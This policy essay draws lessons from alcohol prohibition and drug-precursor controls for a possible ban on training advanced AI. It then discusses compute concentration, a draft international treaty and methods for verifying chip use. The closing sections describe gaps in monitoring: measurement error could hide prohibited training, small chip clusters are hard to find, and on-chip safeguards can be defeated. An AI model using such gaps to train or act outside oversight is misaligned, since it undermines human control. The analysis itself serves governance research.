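Smugglers would prefer fentanyl because it is less bulky than heroin, but that does not explain why they took so long to switch. The United States had banned heroin in 1924, and fentanyl had existed for half a century by 2013. European countries also ban heroin, but fentanyl has not replaced it in most of them. Estonia was an early exception, and fentanyl took over there in the 2000s after heroin became scarce. Fentanyl is also much cheaper to make than heroin, which would attract dealers even if nobody searched their shipments.

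The main objection to the iron law is that cannabis has also become stronger where it is legal. The cannabis that American police seized contained about 4 per cent THC, its main intoxicating ingredient, in 1995 and about 12 per cent in 2014. That rise fits the iron law, but licensed shops in states that have legalised the drug now sell cannabis flower with around 20 per cent THC, as well as concentrates with more than 60 per cent. Growers compete on the THC figure printed on the packet, and many customers want a high one. Some governments have also taxed cannabis by weight, which favours strong products for the same reason that a risk based on weight does.

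Strength can therefore rise with or without a ban, depending on what customers like. Prohibition's effect was clearer because many drinkers preferred beer and went back to it when they could. A legal market also gives the government a way to limit strength. Vermont, for example, caps THC in cannabis flower at 30 per cent, a rule illegal dealers have no reason to follow. A limit on compute might similarly reward efficiency, since developers would gain by getting more capability from each chip.

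### Poisoned alcohol

A legal distiller who sells bad liquor can lose customers, a licence or a lawsuit. People who bought bootleg liquor often did not know who had made it or what was in it, and many of the producers were amateurs. Some of the worst poisonings began with alcohol that the government had deliberately made undrinkable.

Factories needed alcohol for solvents and other products. Since the early 1900s, the federal government had let them buy it without paying the liquor tax if the producer "denatured" it by adding substances that made it unfit to drink, including benzine, formaldehyde and methanol (wood alcohol). Under Prohibition, bootleggers obtained this industrial alcohol and redistilled it to remove the additives. In the mid-1920s the government responded by requiring far more methanol, which is nearly impossible to remove that way. The body turns methanol into formic acid,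 which can cause blindness and death.

Defenders of the policy blamed the drinkers. Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the most powerful group behind Prohibition, said that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was committing suicide. Thornton quotes the humorist Will Rogers, who joked that governments used to kill only with bullets and now did it "by the quart".

Nobody knows how many people died from poisoned liquor. Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, described 25 deaths from wood alcohol in the city over three days in October 1928, and claimed that poisoned liquor had killed 11,700 Americans in 1927. A more recent account attributes at least 1,600 deaths a year to the government's additives alone. Thornton cites a count of 4,154 deaths from poisoned liquor in 1925, up from 1,064 in 1920. Jacks and colleagues, who collected several of these estimates, call them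 imprecise and their methods unclear. Bootleggers were already selling methanol and badly distilled liquor before the government tightened its rules, so the additives cannot account for every death.

Jacks and colleagues looked for the effect in city death rates after repeal, using records from 1933 to 1936 for 946 cities with between 10,000 and 400,000 people. As in their research on infant deaths, they compared changes in death rates in newly "wet" cities with changes in cities that were still dry, adjusting for local differences such as retail sales and hospital beds.

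Deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6 per cent in cities that allowed alcohol. That amounts to 3,277 fewer urban deaths a year, within the range of the older estimates. City records grouped poisonings with other accidents, including lightning strikes and attacks by venomous animals. Fewer accidental poisonings are still the most likely explanation, because easier access to alcohol should otherwise have caused more accidents. Deaths from causes unrelated to alcohol, such as diabetes and appendicitis, did not change, so a general improvement in health probably doesn't explain the drop.

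Individual death records from Ohio show a 30 per cent drop in deaths from one category of poisoning between 1931–33 and 1934–36. It is hard to tell how much of this drop legalisation caused, because overall mortality also fell by 16.7 per cent and the whole state legalised alcohol in 1934, leaving no dry areas for comparison.

The city result may also depend on the South. When the economists removed 135 cities with large Black populations, nearly all of them Southern, the other 811 showed no clear fall in accidents, homicides and suicides combined. In a separate analysis of 360 larger cities over a longer period, the reduction in accidental deaths was no longer statistically clear by the fourth year after repeal. Safer liquor should have prevented poisonings permanently, but drunken accidents may have increased as people drank more.

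Adding methanol was a policy choice, and a government could enforce a ban without it. Contamination by dealers is harder to prevent, and stronger drugs make it more dangerous. Two milligrams of fentanyl can kill someone who is not used to opioids. A dealer who mixes a powder badly may put an extra milligram into a dose, which would hardly matter with heroin. With fentanyl, it is like adding 50 milligrams of heroin.

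### Violence without courts

Disputes are common in legal trade as well. Americans brought 13.6 million civil cases in state courts in 2006 (Owens 2009, *Are underground markets really more violent?*). A brewer can sue a bar that does not pay for its beer, but a bootlegger cannot, and may use threats or a gun instead. Illegal traders may also use force to drive out competitors or control their own workers, and they have less to lose because they are already breaking the law. One study of New York City in the late 1980s estimated that 74 per cent of drug-related homicides arose from the drug trade itself, and the rest from intoxication or from users committing crimes to pay for drugs.

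Alcohol also causes fights and beatings, so a ban that reduces drinking should prevent some killings. The ban could therefore raise or lower homicides overall.

According to Owens, a 1995 study by Douglas Eckberg showed that almost the entire rise in the national homicide rate between 1900 and 1933 came from the addition of new states to the data, along with some undercounting before 1907. A graph of this rate is the usual evidence against Prohibition. Thornton reports that the rate rose from 6 per 100,000 people before Prohibition to nearly 10 in 1933, then fell after repeal. The early figures covered only states that reported causes of death to the Census Bureau. There were ten in 1900, and the last joined in 1933. Many latecomers had high murder rates. If ten states with a rate of 4 report at first, and ten equally populous states with a rate of 10 join later, the "national" rate rises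 from 4 to 7 although no state has become more violent.

Miron (1999), in *Violence and the U.S. Prohibitions of Drug and Alcohol*, compared the uncorrected homicide figures with federal spending on alcohol and drug enforcement from 1900 to 1995. He found that homicide rose when enforcement increased, and concluded that the two bans had substantially raised the homicide rate. This result may not be due only to the faulty figures, since a later study by Gary Jensen found that the corrected homicide rate was also higher when more states had anti-alcohol laws. But it is hard to use a single national series to separate the effect of a ban from other changes of the period, such as the growth of cities.

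Comparing states helps with this problem, because 32 of them had restricted alcohol before national Prohibition. Owens found no net increase in murder when states banned the trade, and weak evidence that the strictest laws reduced it. Urbanisation explained much of the change in homicide over the period. Livingston (2016), in *Murder and the black market*, studied cities from 1911 to 1929, reasoning that city dwellers generally opposed the state bans and had not chosen them. Homicides fell as soon as enforcement began, but after three years the laws had no measurable effect. Livingston suggests that people first drank what they had stored, so the illegal trade and its violence took time to grow.

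An unchanged total could still hide two opposite effects. Owens (2014), in *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence*, tried to separate them using victims' ages. In modern American data, victims of violence in illegal markets are 60 per cent more likely than other homicide victims to be in their twenties. People who die in drunken fights or family violence are more often under 20 or over 30. Owens reports that when states banned alcohol, homicide rates for people in their twenties rose by as much as 18 per cent relative to those for younger and older people. The change was largest in northern, urban states with many immigrants, where popular accounts place most of the gang violence. Early death records did not give the circumstances of each killing, so this method assumes that the link between age and type of violence was similar a century ago.

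Repeal ought to reverse these effects. In the first version of their city study, from December 2020, Jacks and colleagues reported that homicide fell by 14.7 per cent in cities that allowed alcohol. The summary of the revised version, from May 2023, omits this result because a change of statistical method made it too uncertain. The first version used the logarithm of the death rate. Zero has no logarithm, and 38 per cent of the observations, each covering one city in one year, had no murders, so the economists added one death to every count. This can distort the result in a small city, where a drop from one murder to none is counted as a halving, from two to one.

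The revised version uses a Poisson model, which is designed for counts that can include zero. The estimated fall in homicide shrinks to about 10.8 per cent, and the margin of error includes no fall at all. Repeal may still have reduced homicide, since the separate analysis of larger cities still finds a drop of roughly 15 per cent in the first two or three years. That is similar in size to the increase that the economist Camilo García-Jimeno attributes to enforcement under Prohibition. But Jacks and colleagues give more weight to the results for the full set of cities.

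Evidence from South Carolina suggests that vigorous enforcement can increase violence. In 1893 the state banned private liquor sales and opened its own shops, called dispensaries, which sold sealed bottles during the day and allowed no drinking on the premises. This was a state monopoly rather than a full ban, but the shops charged high prices and often watered the liquor, and bootleggers competed with them. In *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails*, Bodenhorn (2016) concludes that homicide rose by about 30 to 60 per cent in counties that enforced the law more vigorously.

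Enforcement varied widely between counties. Between 1893 and 1902, courts in Charleston County convicted 35 people of breaking the liquor law, while those in the less populous Spartanburg County convicted 151. Bodenhorn found that counties with more liquor prosecutions tended to have fewer homicide prosecutions before the 1893 law, but more after it. Statewide, homicide prosecutions rose from an average of 122 a year to 212. Bodenhorn also found that the increase began as soon as the law took effect, which counts against Livingston's suggestion that stored alcohol delays the violence.

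These figures count people on trial, so one killing might be counted several times. Prosecutors who became stricter about liquor may also have become stricter about murder, which would make violence appear to rise with enforcement. About half of the largest estimated increase occurred in counties with no liquor prosecutions, where the theory predicts less drunken violence and little fighting among bootleggers. The effect of enforcement disappears if the comparison covers only 1891 to 1894, although it returns when Bodenhorn drops 1893, the year the law took effect, and adds 1895.

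Some of the violence came directly from enforcement. The governor sent state constables into towns that resisted the law, and in March 1894 a clash at the Darlington railway station killed two residents and a constable. A crowd then looted the town's dispensary and burned it down. Such deaths support the view that strict enforcement can get people killed, but they do not show that bootleggers were killing each other over business.

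Mexico's cocaine trade suggests a different link between enforcement and violence. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) connects cocaine shortages with violence in the Mexican drug war. Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The paper argues that when demand is inelastic, a shortage raises sellers' total revenue, so traffickers have more money to fight over and no court to settle who owns it. Mexico's government was also fighting the cartels during those years, so shortages were one of several causes of the violence.

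The research gives good reason to think that illegal markets create violence and that stricter enforcement can make it worse. It does not establish that Prohibition raised the total number of murders, because a drop in drunken violence may have offset the killings in the illegal alcohol trade.

### The conditions behind these adaptations

Alcohol and drugs suit this kind of trade unusually well. Bootleggers could switch from beer to whiskey because millions of people wanted alcohol and would accept it in another form. A still fits in a cellar, so when federal agents destroyed one, its owner or a competitor could soon build another. Customers also came back week after week, which made territory worth fighting over and gave sellers debts to collect.

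An illegal project to train an advanced AI model would have little in common with the illegal trade in alcohol or drugs. It would need thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity, and its developers might want to use the model themselves rather than sell it. Gangs would have no sales territory to fight over. But the developers would need to succeed only once, because copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

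Selling those copies, or access to a forbidden AI service, would be much more like selling drugs. The sellers could be small and numerous, and people who paid for access would keep coming back. Buyers would also find it hard to tell whether someone had tampered with the weights, much as drinkers in 1927 could not tell whether a bottle contained methanol.

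## Cutting off a scarce ingredient in the drug trade

Bootleggers could easily replace their stills and ingredients, but the makers of some other drugs depend on an ingredient that is much harder to replace. Since the 1980s, governments have tried to stop production of these drugs by cutting off the supply of that ingredient. This is input control, enforcement aimed at an ingredient or tool that producers need. For a ban on training advanced AI, the equivalent input would be AI chips, so these campaigns are the closest historical test of whether a ban can last when production depends on something scarce.

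Giommoni (2024) distinguishes two kinds of chemicals that drug makers need in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. A precursor becomes part of the drug's molecule, as ephedrine does in methamphetamine. An essential chemical aids the reaction without ending up in the product, as potassium permanganate does in cocaine. When a government restricts either kind, producers can quit, find another recipe, or smuggle and steal what they used to buy. Switching to a new recipe or source takes time, and they make less of the drug until they finish.

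That temporary shortage matters far more than the cost of the chemical. Suppose a gram of a drug sells for $100 and takes $2 worth of an ingredient to make. If new rules triple the ingredient's price, the producer pays $4 more per gram, and the street price might rise by 4 per cent. But if the rules leave producers with only half the ingredient they need, users can buy only half as much of the drug. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, the street price would have to quadruple to halve the amount users want to buy (4^−0.5 = 0.5).

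### Quaaludes

The clearest success was against methaqualone, a sedative that American doctors prescribed from the mid-1960s, mostly under the brand name Quaalude. By 1981 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ranked its use second only to marijuana, according to PBS. Some users bought prescriptions for about $100 in cash at "stress clinics". The DEA estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the world's methaqualone went into the illegal trade. Much of it left legal factories as powder, which traffickers in Colombia pressed into counterfeit pills.

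American regulators put methaqualone, sold as Quaaludes, under strict controls in 1973 and lowered the production quota every year. According to the history site Points, warehouse thefts and corrupt prescriptions kept the illegal market going anyway. Gene Haislip, the DEA's third-ranking official, focused on the supply of methaqualone powder, which came from manufacturers in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China, and persuaded their governments to restrict it. By 1984, about four years after Haislip flew to Colombia to look into the trade, Quaaludes had nearly disappeared from the United States. The last American manufacturer had stopped making them, and Congress banned the drug outright that year.

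The American trade never recovered. One reason is that methaqualone is harder to make than methamphetamine, as NBC Bay Area notes in *Emeryville Lab Busted in Quaalude Cartel Case*, a report on a much later DEA raid. Agents found three kilograms, enough for about 6,000 doses, while the market had once absorbed 20 million pills. But illegal chemists can make the drug if enough people want it, and methaqualone is still common in South Africa, where users smoke it. American users could also turn to other sedatives, such as Valium, which dealers sometimes sold as counterfeit Quaaludes. The campaign eliminated one drug, but its effect on overall sedative misuse is much less certain.

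### Methamphetamine

Methamphetamine seemed to have the same weak point. People can make it at home, but its usual precursors, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, come from a complex industrial process. Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. But cutting off the supply was difficult because millions of people took the same chemicals for colds and blocked noses.

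In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors reaching American methamphetamine makers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by 50 per cent, and use among people under arrest by 55 per cent. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, a tripled price would reduce consumption by 42 per cent, which is close to these falls. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

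Closing two companies brought a real but brief benefit. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions approached their old levels after about 18 months. If admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back evenly over those 18 months, the closures would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions (half of 18, times a half).

The size of the price shock is disputed. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, cite a federal price series with no increase in 1995. Both sets of prices come largely from undercover purchases by agents, which are a poor sample of the market. Evidence from drug tests is more consistent. In San Diego, 41 per cent of arrested men tested positive for methamphetamine in 1994 and 29 per cent in 1996.

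James Cunningham and co-authors have studied more than twenty such rules in the United States, Canada and Mexico. They project the earlier trend in a measure such as hospital admissions past the date of a new rule, then check whether the real figures differ from it. In three western states, they found that admissions fell by 48 to 71 per cent after the 1995 rules and by 38 to 61 per cent after another set in 1997. The effects had almost vanished within 6 to 24 months.

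Researchers using this method can attribute a change to a rule when it had another cause. Cunningham's work also links a 35 per cent fall in Californian admissions to the first federal controls, in 1989. But Reuter and Caulkins point out that emergency-room cases involving other drugs fell by about a quarter at the same time, during a crackdown on Colombian cocaine traffickers. Giommoni, who reviewed twelve of Cunningham's studies, considers them a major contribution but objects that similar rules had very uneven effects and that the studies' assumed start dates for a rule's effects are sometimes implausibly early.

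Producers recovered partly by exploiting exemptions. The 1989 controls covered bulk powder, so producers bought tablets. The 1995 rules covered tablets containing only ephedrine, so they moved to pseudoephedrine and mixed remedies. The 1997 rules covered those products but exempted blister packs, which producers then began buying. The exemptions existed to protect the trade in cold medicines. The Oregonian's *Lobbyists And Loopholes* (2004) traces them to 1986, when a drug-industry lobbyist noticed ephedrine and pseudoephedrine on a list of chemicals that the DEA wanted companies to keep records of.

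Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted the cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer bought, and most states required identification. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that acted at different times and found that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent. There was no detectable change in consumption or in the price adjusted for quality, probably because Mexican imports filled the gap. Fewer home laboratories still meant fewer fires and less toxic waste, but this gain was partly temporary. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that laboratory incidents declined through 2007 and then rose again, as producers found new ways to collect pills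 and a simpler recipe that needed only small quantities.

Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports from 2005 and banned nearly all use of it in 2008. Large producers there responded by switching to a recipe that starts from phenyl-2-propanone, or P2P, and needs no pseudoephedrine. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine in the United States was made this way, according to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*. The new recipe suited large factories, so after two decades of controls the drug was cheaper and purer than before. According to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, while purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

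### The Australian heroin shortage

Around Christmas 2000, heroin suddenly became scarce in Sydney and other Australian cities. The price of a gram in Sydney rose from about A$220 to A$320, and purity fell. Opioid overdose deaths among Australians aged 15 to 54 dropped from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001. Heroin became easier to find again within a year or two, but deaths stayed below 400 a year into the mid-2000s. Some users switched to injecting cocaine or methamphetamine, which offset part of the benefit.

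The Taliban's July 2000 ban on poppy growing in Afghanistan is unlikely to have caused the shortage, although Dobkin and colleagues attribute it to the ban. The ban reduced the harvest of spring 2001, several months after the shortage began, and most of Australia's heroin came from Myanmar. Australian police credited their arrests of major importers. But overdose deaths also fell by about a third in British Columbia, which bought heroin from South-East Asia too, so something probably happened nearer the source. Traffickers there may have been moving into methamphetamine.

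The Australian shortage was of a finished drug and wasn't caused by government restrictions on an ingredient, but it is still useful evidence about recovery. Australia is an island with a few large importers, and the death rate stayed low long after the initial shock. A shortage may do lasting good if it continues long enough for people to quit, enter treatment or never start.

### The Taliban's opium ban

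The Taliban returned to power in 2021 and banned poppy growing again in April 2022. Afghanistan was then producing about 80 per cent of the world's illegal opium, the raw material for heroin. Farmers planted 232,000 hectares in 2022 and fewer than 13,000 in each of the next three years. By 2025 the opium harvest had fallen from about 6,200 tonnes to 300. No other input control described here removed so much of the world's supply.

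Users abroad felt the loss slowly because opium keeps for years and traders had large stocks. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in its *World Drug Report 2026* that these stocks could last until the end of 2026, KabulNow (2026) reports. The price of heroin, adjusted for purity, nearly doubled in 12 national markets between 2023 and 2024. But in 2026, four years after the ban, Europe still showed only early signs of a shrinking supply.

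By then Afghan farmers were planting again. UNODC's latest survey, from October 2026, estimated the poppy area at more than 43,000 hectares, over four times the 2025 figure, and the opium harvest at just under 1,500 tonnes. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) reports that some farmers hid small plots in cereal fields or behind compound walls, and others staggered their planting to avoid detection. Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that a Taliban spokesman rejected the findings. UNODC considers it too early to tell whether the increase will continue.

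The shortage gave farmers a strong reason to break the ban. Opium sold for less than $100 a kilogram before the ban and about $500 in 2026. At that price, the 2026 harvest would be worth roughly $750 million, more than the 6,200 tonnes harvested in 2022 would have earned at the old price. Farmers probably received less than that, since prices vary widely between regions, but the price increase explains why a ban becomes harder to maintain as it succeeds. Poverty also pushed farmers towards poppy. In *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026), farmers described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops, and some had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy there.

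Other countries have replaced little of the lost crop so far. Myanmar's poppy area reached a ten-year high of 53,100 hectares in 2025 (Mishra, 2025), but it had grown by only 7,900 hectares in a year, while Afghanistan's had shrunk by more than 220,000. The greater danger may be that people switch drugs. The *World Drug Report* warned that traffickers and users could turn from heroin to more dangerous synthetic opioids, according to Amu TV (2026).

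### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Traffickers in Mexico make fentanyl from chemicals they buy mainly from China. Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States peaked at about 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third.

*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., 2026) argues that a major disruption in the supply of fentanyl could explain much of the drop in deaths. It combines American and Canadian government data with Reddit posts, where mentions of fentanyl shortages jumped in mid-2023. The drug also became weaker, with the average purity of fentanyl powder in DEA tests falling from about 19.5 per cent in 2023 to 11 per cent in 2024. Deaths fell at about the same time in Canada, where gangs make their own fentanyl with Chinese chemicals. Caulkins, a co-author,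 told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the parallel was striking because the two countries have very different drug policies.

Rival explanations include easier access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and more people receiving treatment. The Cato Institute also gives weight to safer habits among users, while accepting that a supply shock may have contributed. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

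Each of these could have saved lives or lowered the death count, but none would make fentanyl weaker or prompt users to complain of shortages. A $344 million federal trial of community programmes, including naloxone and treatment, found no clear reduction in opioid deaths. This is only modest evidence against the programmes, because the trial measured deaths in 2021 and 2022, before the national decline. Deaths also fell earlier in much of the eastern United States than in the West, which complicates the case for a single shock.

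The evidence for a shortage is stronger than the evidence that China caused it. Vangelov and colleagues consider a link to Chinese government action possible. China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs in August 2022 and resumed it only in November 2023, after deaths had begun to fall. It began controlling three important fentanyl ingredients in September 2024, but Chinese authorities may have acted against chemical sellers earlier for their own reasons. In Mexico, a leading faction of the Sinaloa cartel reportedly ordered producers in its territory to stop making fentanyl in 2023, but that would not explain the fall in Canada.

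If ingredient controls were responsible, they achieved far more than seizing the finished drug usually does. Caulkins told Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that when traffickers lose a big shipment, they "can usually just replace it." Traffickers may eventually replace the controlled ingredients too. An InSight Crime investigation describes brokers who find "pre-precursors" for Mexican producers. These are less regulated chemicals from an earlier step in the process, which the producers can use to make the controlled ingredients themselves. Traffickers have also continued to introduce other synthetic drugs.

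### Conditions for lasting success

Five conditions separate the lasting shortages from the brief ones. The table gives a judgement on each case. A "substitute" is another input producers can use to make the same drug.

| Case | Few producers of the input | Few legal uses to protect | No close substitute | Cooperation between countries | Slow route to new sources | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
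| Methaqualone, 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanent in the US |
| Methamphetamine, 1995 | Yes | No | No | Partial | No | 4 months for price, about 18 for harm |
| Cold-medicine laws, 2004–06 | Yes, but many shops | No | No | Partial | No | No detectable effect on use |
| Australian heroin, 2001 | Few importers | Yes | Not relevant | Unclear | Yes | Deaths low for years |
| Afghan opium, 2022 | No, but one dominant country | Yes | Yes for heroin | Little | Partly, because of stocks | Three very small harvests, then a partial recovery |
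| Fentanyl, 2023 | Unclear | No | No | Partial | Unclear | At least 18 months |

Methaqualone met all five conditions, so we cannot tell from it which mattered most. The failures are more informative. Having few producers was clearly not enough for methamphetamine. Only nine factories made its precursors, but they supplied thousands of legal buyers, and traffickers needed to find only a few careless or corrupt ones. Afghanistan suggests that having few producers was not strictly necessary either. The Taliban cut poppy cultivation by 95 per cent even though hundreds of thousands of people worked in the fields, but they used a degree of coercion that few governments could.

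Exemptions for cold medicine weakened American controls on methamphetamine for nearly two decades, because traffickers used each exemption as their next source. Methaqualone was easier to ban because doctors could prescribe other sedatives. In 2008, Mexico banned nearly all uses of pseudoephedrine, the cold medicine ingredient used to make methamphetamine, but the ban did not keep the drug scarce.

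The Mexican ban failed because producers could switch to P2P, which let them make the same drug without the banned ingredient. Pre-precursors could similarly let producers make fentanyl without banned ingredients. The lack of a substitute is therefore the condition with the strongest support. A ban can also succeed against one drug while users switch to another, as some did from methaqualone to Valium and as Europeans may from heroin to synthetic opioids.

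Cooperation mattered most where several countries could supply the input. Haislip needed four governments to act, and if one had refused, traffickers might still have been able to get the powder. The American cold-medicine laws had little effect on use while Mexican factories could still supply the market. The Afghan ban is a partial exception, because Afghanistan had 80 per cent of production and could create a shortage on its own, though it could not stop its farmers from planting across the border.

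How quickly the drug supply recovers depends on how long a new source of the ingredient takes to develop and how much of the ingredient is in storage. In 1995, methamphetamine makers brought the price back down in about four months because another legal product containing their ingredient was already on sale. Opium stocks delayed the shortage abroad for years, and by the time they ran low, Afghan farmers had begun planting again.

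## Whether concentrated computing power makes a ban on training enforceable

Methamphetamine makers got around the controls on ephedrine by making the same drug from another chemical. Developers training a leading AI model have no such substitute for AI chips, and very few companies can manufacture them. Supporters of a ban on training therefore want governments to enforce it through the chips.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. They are writing about regulation in general, but the same properties would matter to a ban on training. They also warn that governments could abuse control over compute to invade privacy or entrench their own power.

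Compute is detectable because a large training run takes so much of it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networks, storage and cooling, and it needs an industrial building and a grid connection large enough to supply it. An owner could still hide the machines underground or inside a factory. Most large data centres also do ordinary computing, so finding one does not show whether anyone is training a model there.

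Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. But anyone can copy a published algorithm, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Computing power is also easy to measure, unlike the talent of a research team. An inspector who knows the number and speed of a site's chips can work out the largest training run the site could complete in a month.

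### Who makes and owns the chips

A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI reports that this memory has three major suppliers, all effectively sold out.

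Epoch AI found that four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. They used only about 12 per cent of the output of the most advanced processor factories, which also supply phones and personal computers. An inspector looking for AI chips would therefore do better to watch the memory and packaging plants, which supply little to anyone else.

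Ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google has the largest share, about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government could therefore cut them off by giving orders to a few cloud companies. About 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

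The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. About 145,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could do that in 100 days. Newer models may well have taken more, since the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and companies seldom publish the figure. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

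A ban on training would be fairly easy to enforce against companies of this kind. The government knows who they are and where their chips are, and their engineers have a great deal to lose. The ban would be much harder to enforce against a secret project or a foreign government, or once training a dangerous model took far fewer chips.

### The proposed international limit

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to deal with these cases and drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full and far more detailed draft treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human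 extinction. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, examines what could make such a regime unworkable.

The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the pause in S. 5493 would apply, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the draft's limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations. For a new run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit all the code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a compute threshold low enough to leave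 a margin for better training methods.

To make the limit enforceable, countries would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors confirmed that they had been destroyed.

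The figure of 16 is based on how long the computation would take. Sixteen unmonitored H100s, running at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic (which is faster but less precise than 16-bit), would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would own that many. Inspectors would struggle to find a group of chips this small. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

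The treaty would also cover new chips. Inspectors would track them through manufacture, packaging and sale until they were installed at a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making chips. Members could sell chips to each other but would normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. The United States and China could also limit how many chips the world made each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to leave the treaty and race ahead.

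These two countries would run the treaty's executive council, and each could veto its decisions. They could send inspectors to suspicious sites at short notice, as the chemical weapons treaty allows, and would rely on their own intelligence services. If a country openly defied the limit, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Barnett writes that in extreme cases this might include military force.

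### Checking what the chips are doing

Most of the world's AI chips would keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to examine how rival states could do this without stealing each other's secrets. An inspector needs to confirm that the chips did the work their owner reported, that no chips at the site did anything else, and that there are no hidden sites.

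They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use equipment: security features inside the chip, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as electricity use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. If each worked well by itself, anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

An inspector could use the sensors' power readings to estimate how many operations a site performed, then compare that estimate with the total for the jobs the owner declared. To check that the owner described the jobs truthfully, the inspector would repeat a sample of them on trusted machines. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days. An error of 10 per cent in the comparison could therefore hide 10^24 operations every month, as much as Scher and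 colleagues would allow in a single training run.

Prohibited training could finish even sooner at larger sites. At the same rate, the chips at New Carlisle could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour, and in three weeks they could perform as many as were used to train Grok 4. A real run would be slower, because so many chips cannot work efficiently on one small model, but occasional visits would clearly not be enough. Connecting the chips with slow cables would partly solve this problem. With present methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

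Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the on-chip features and the external devices until engineers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a secret project and how loyal they were. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure on-chip monitoring, and propose stationing inspectors at the sites until then. If inspectors could not verify what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

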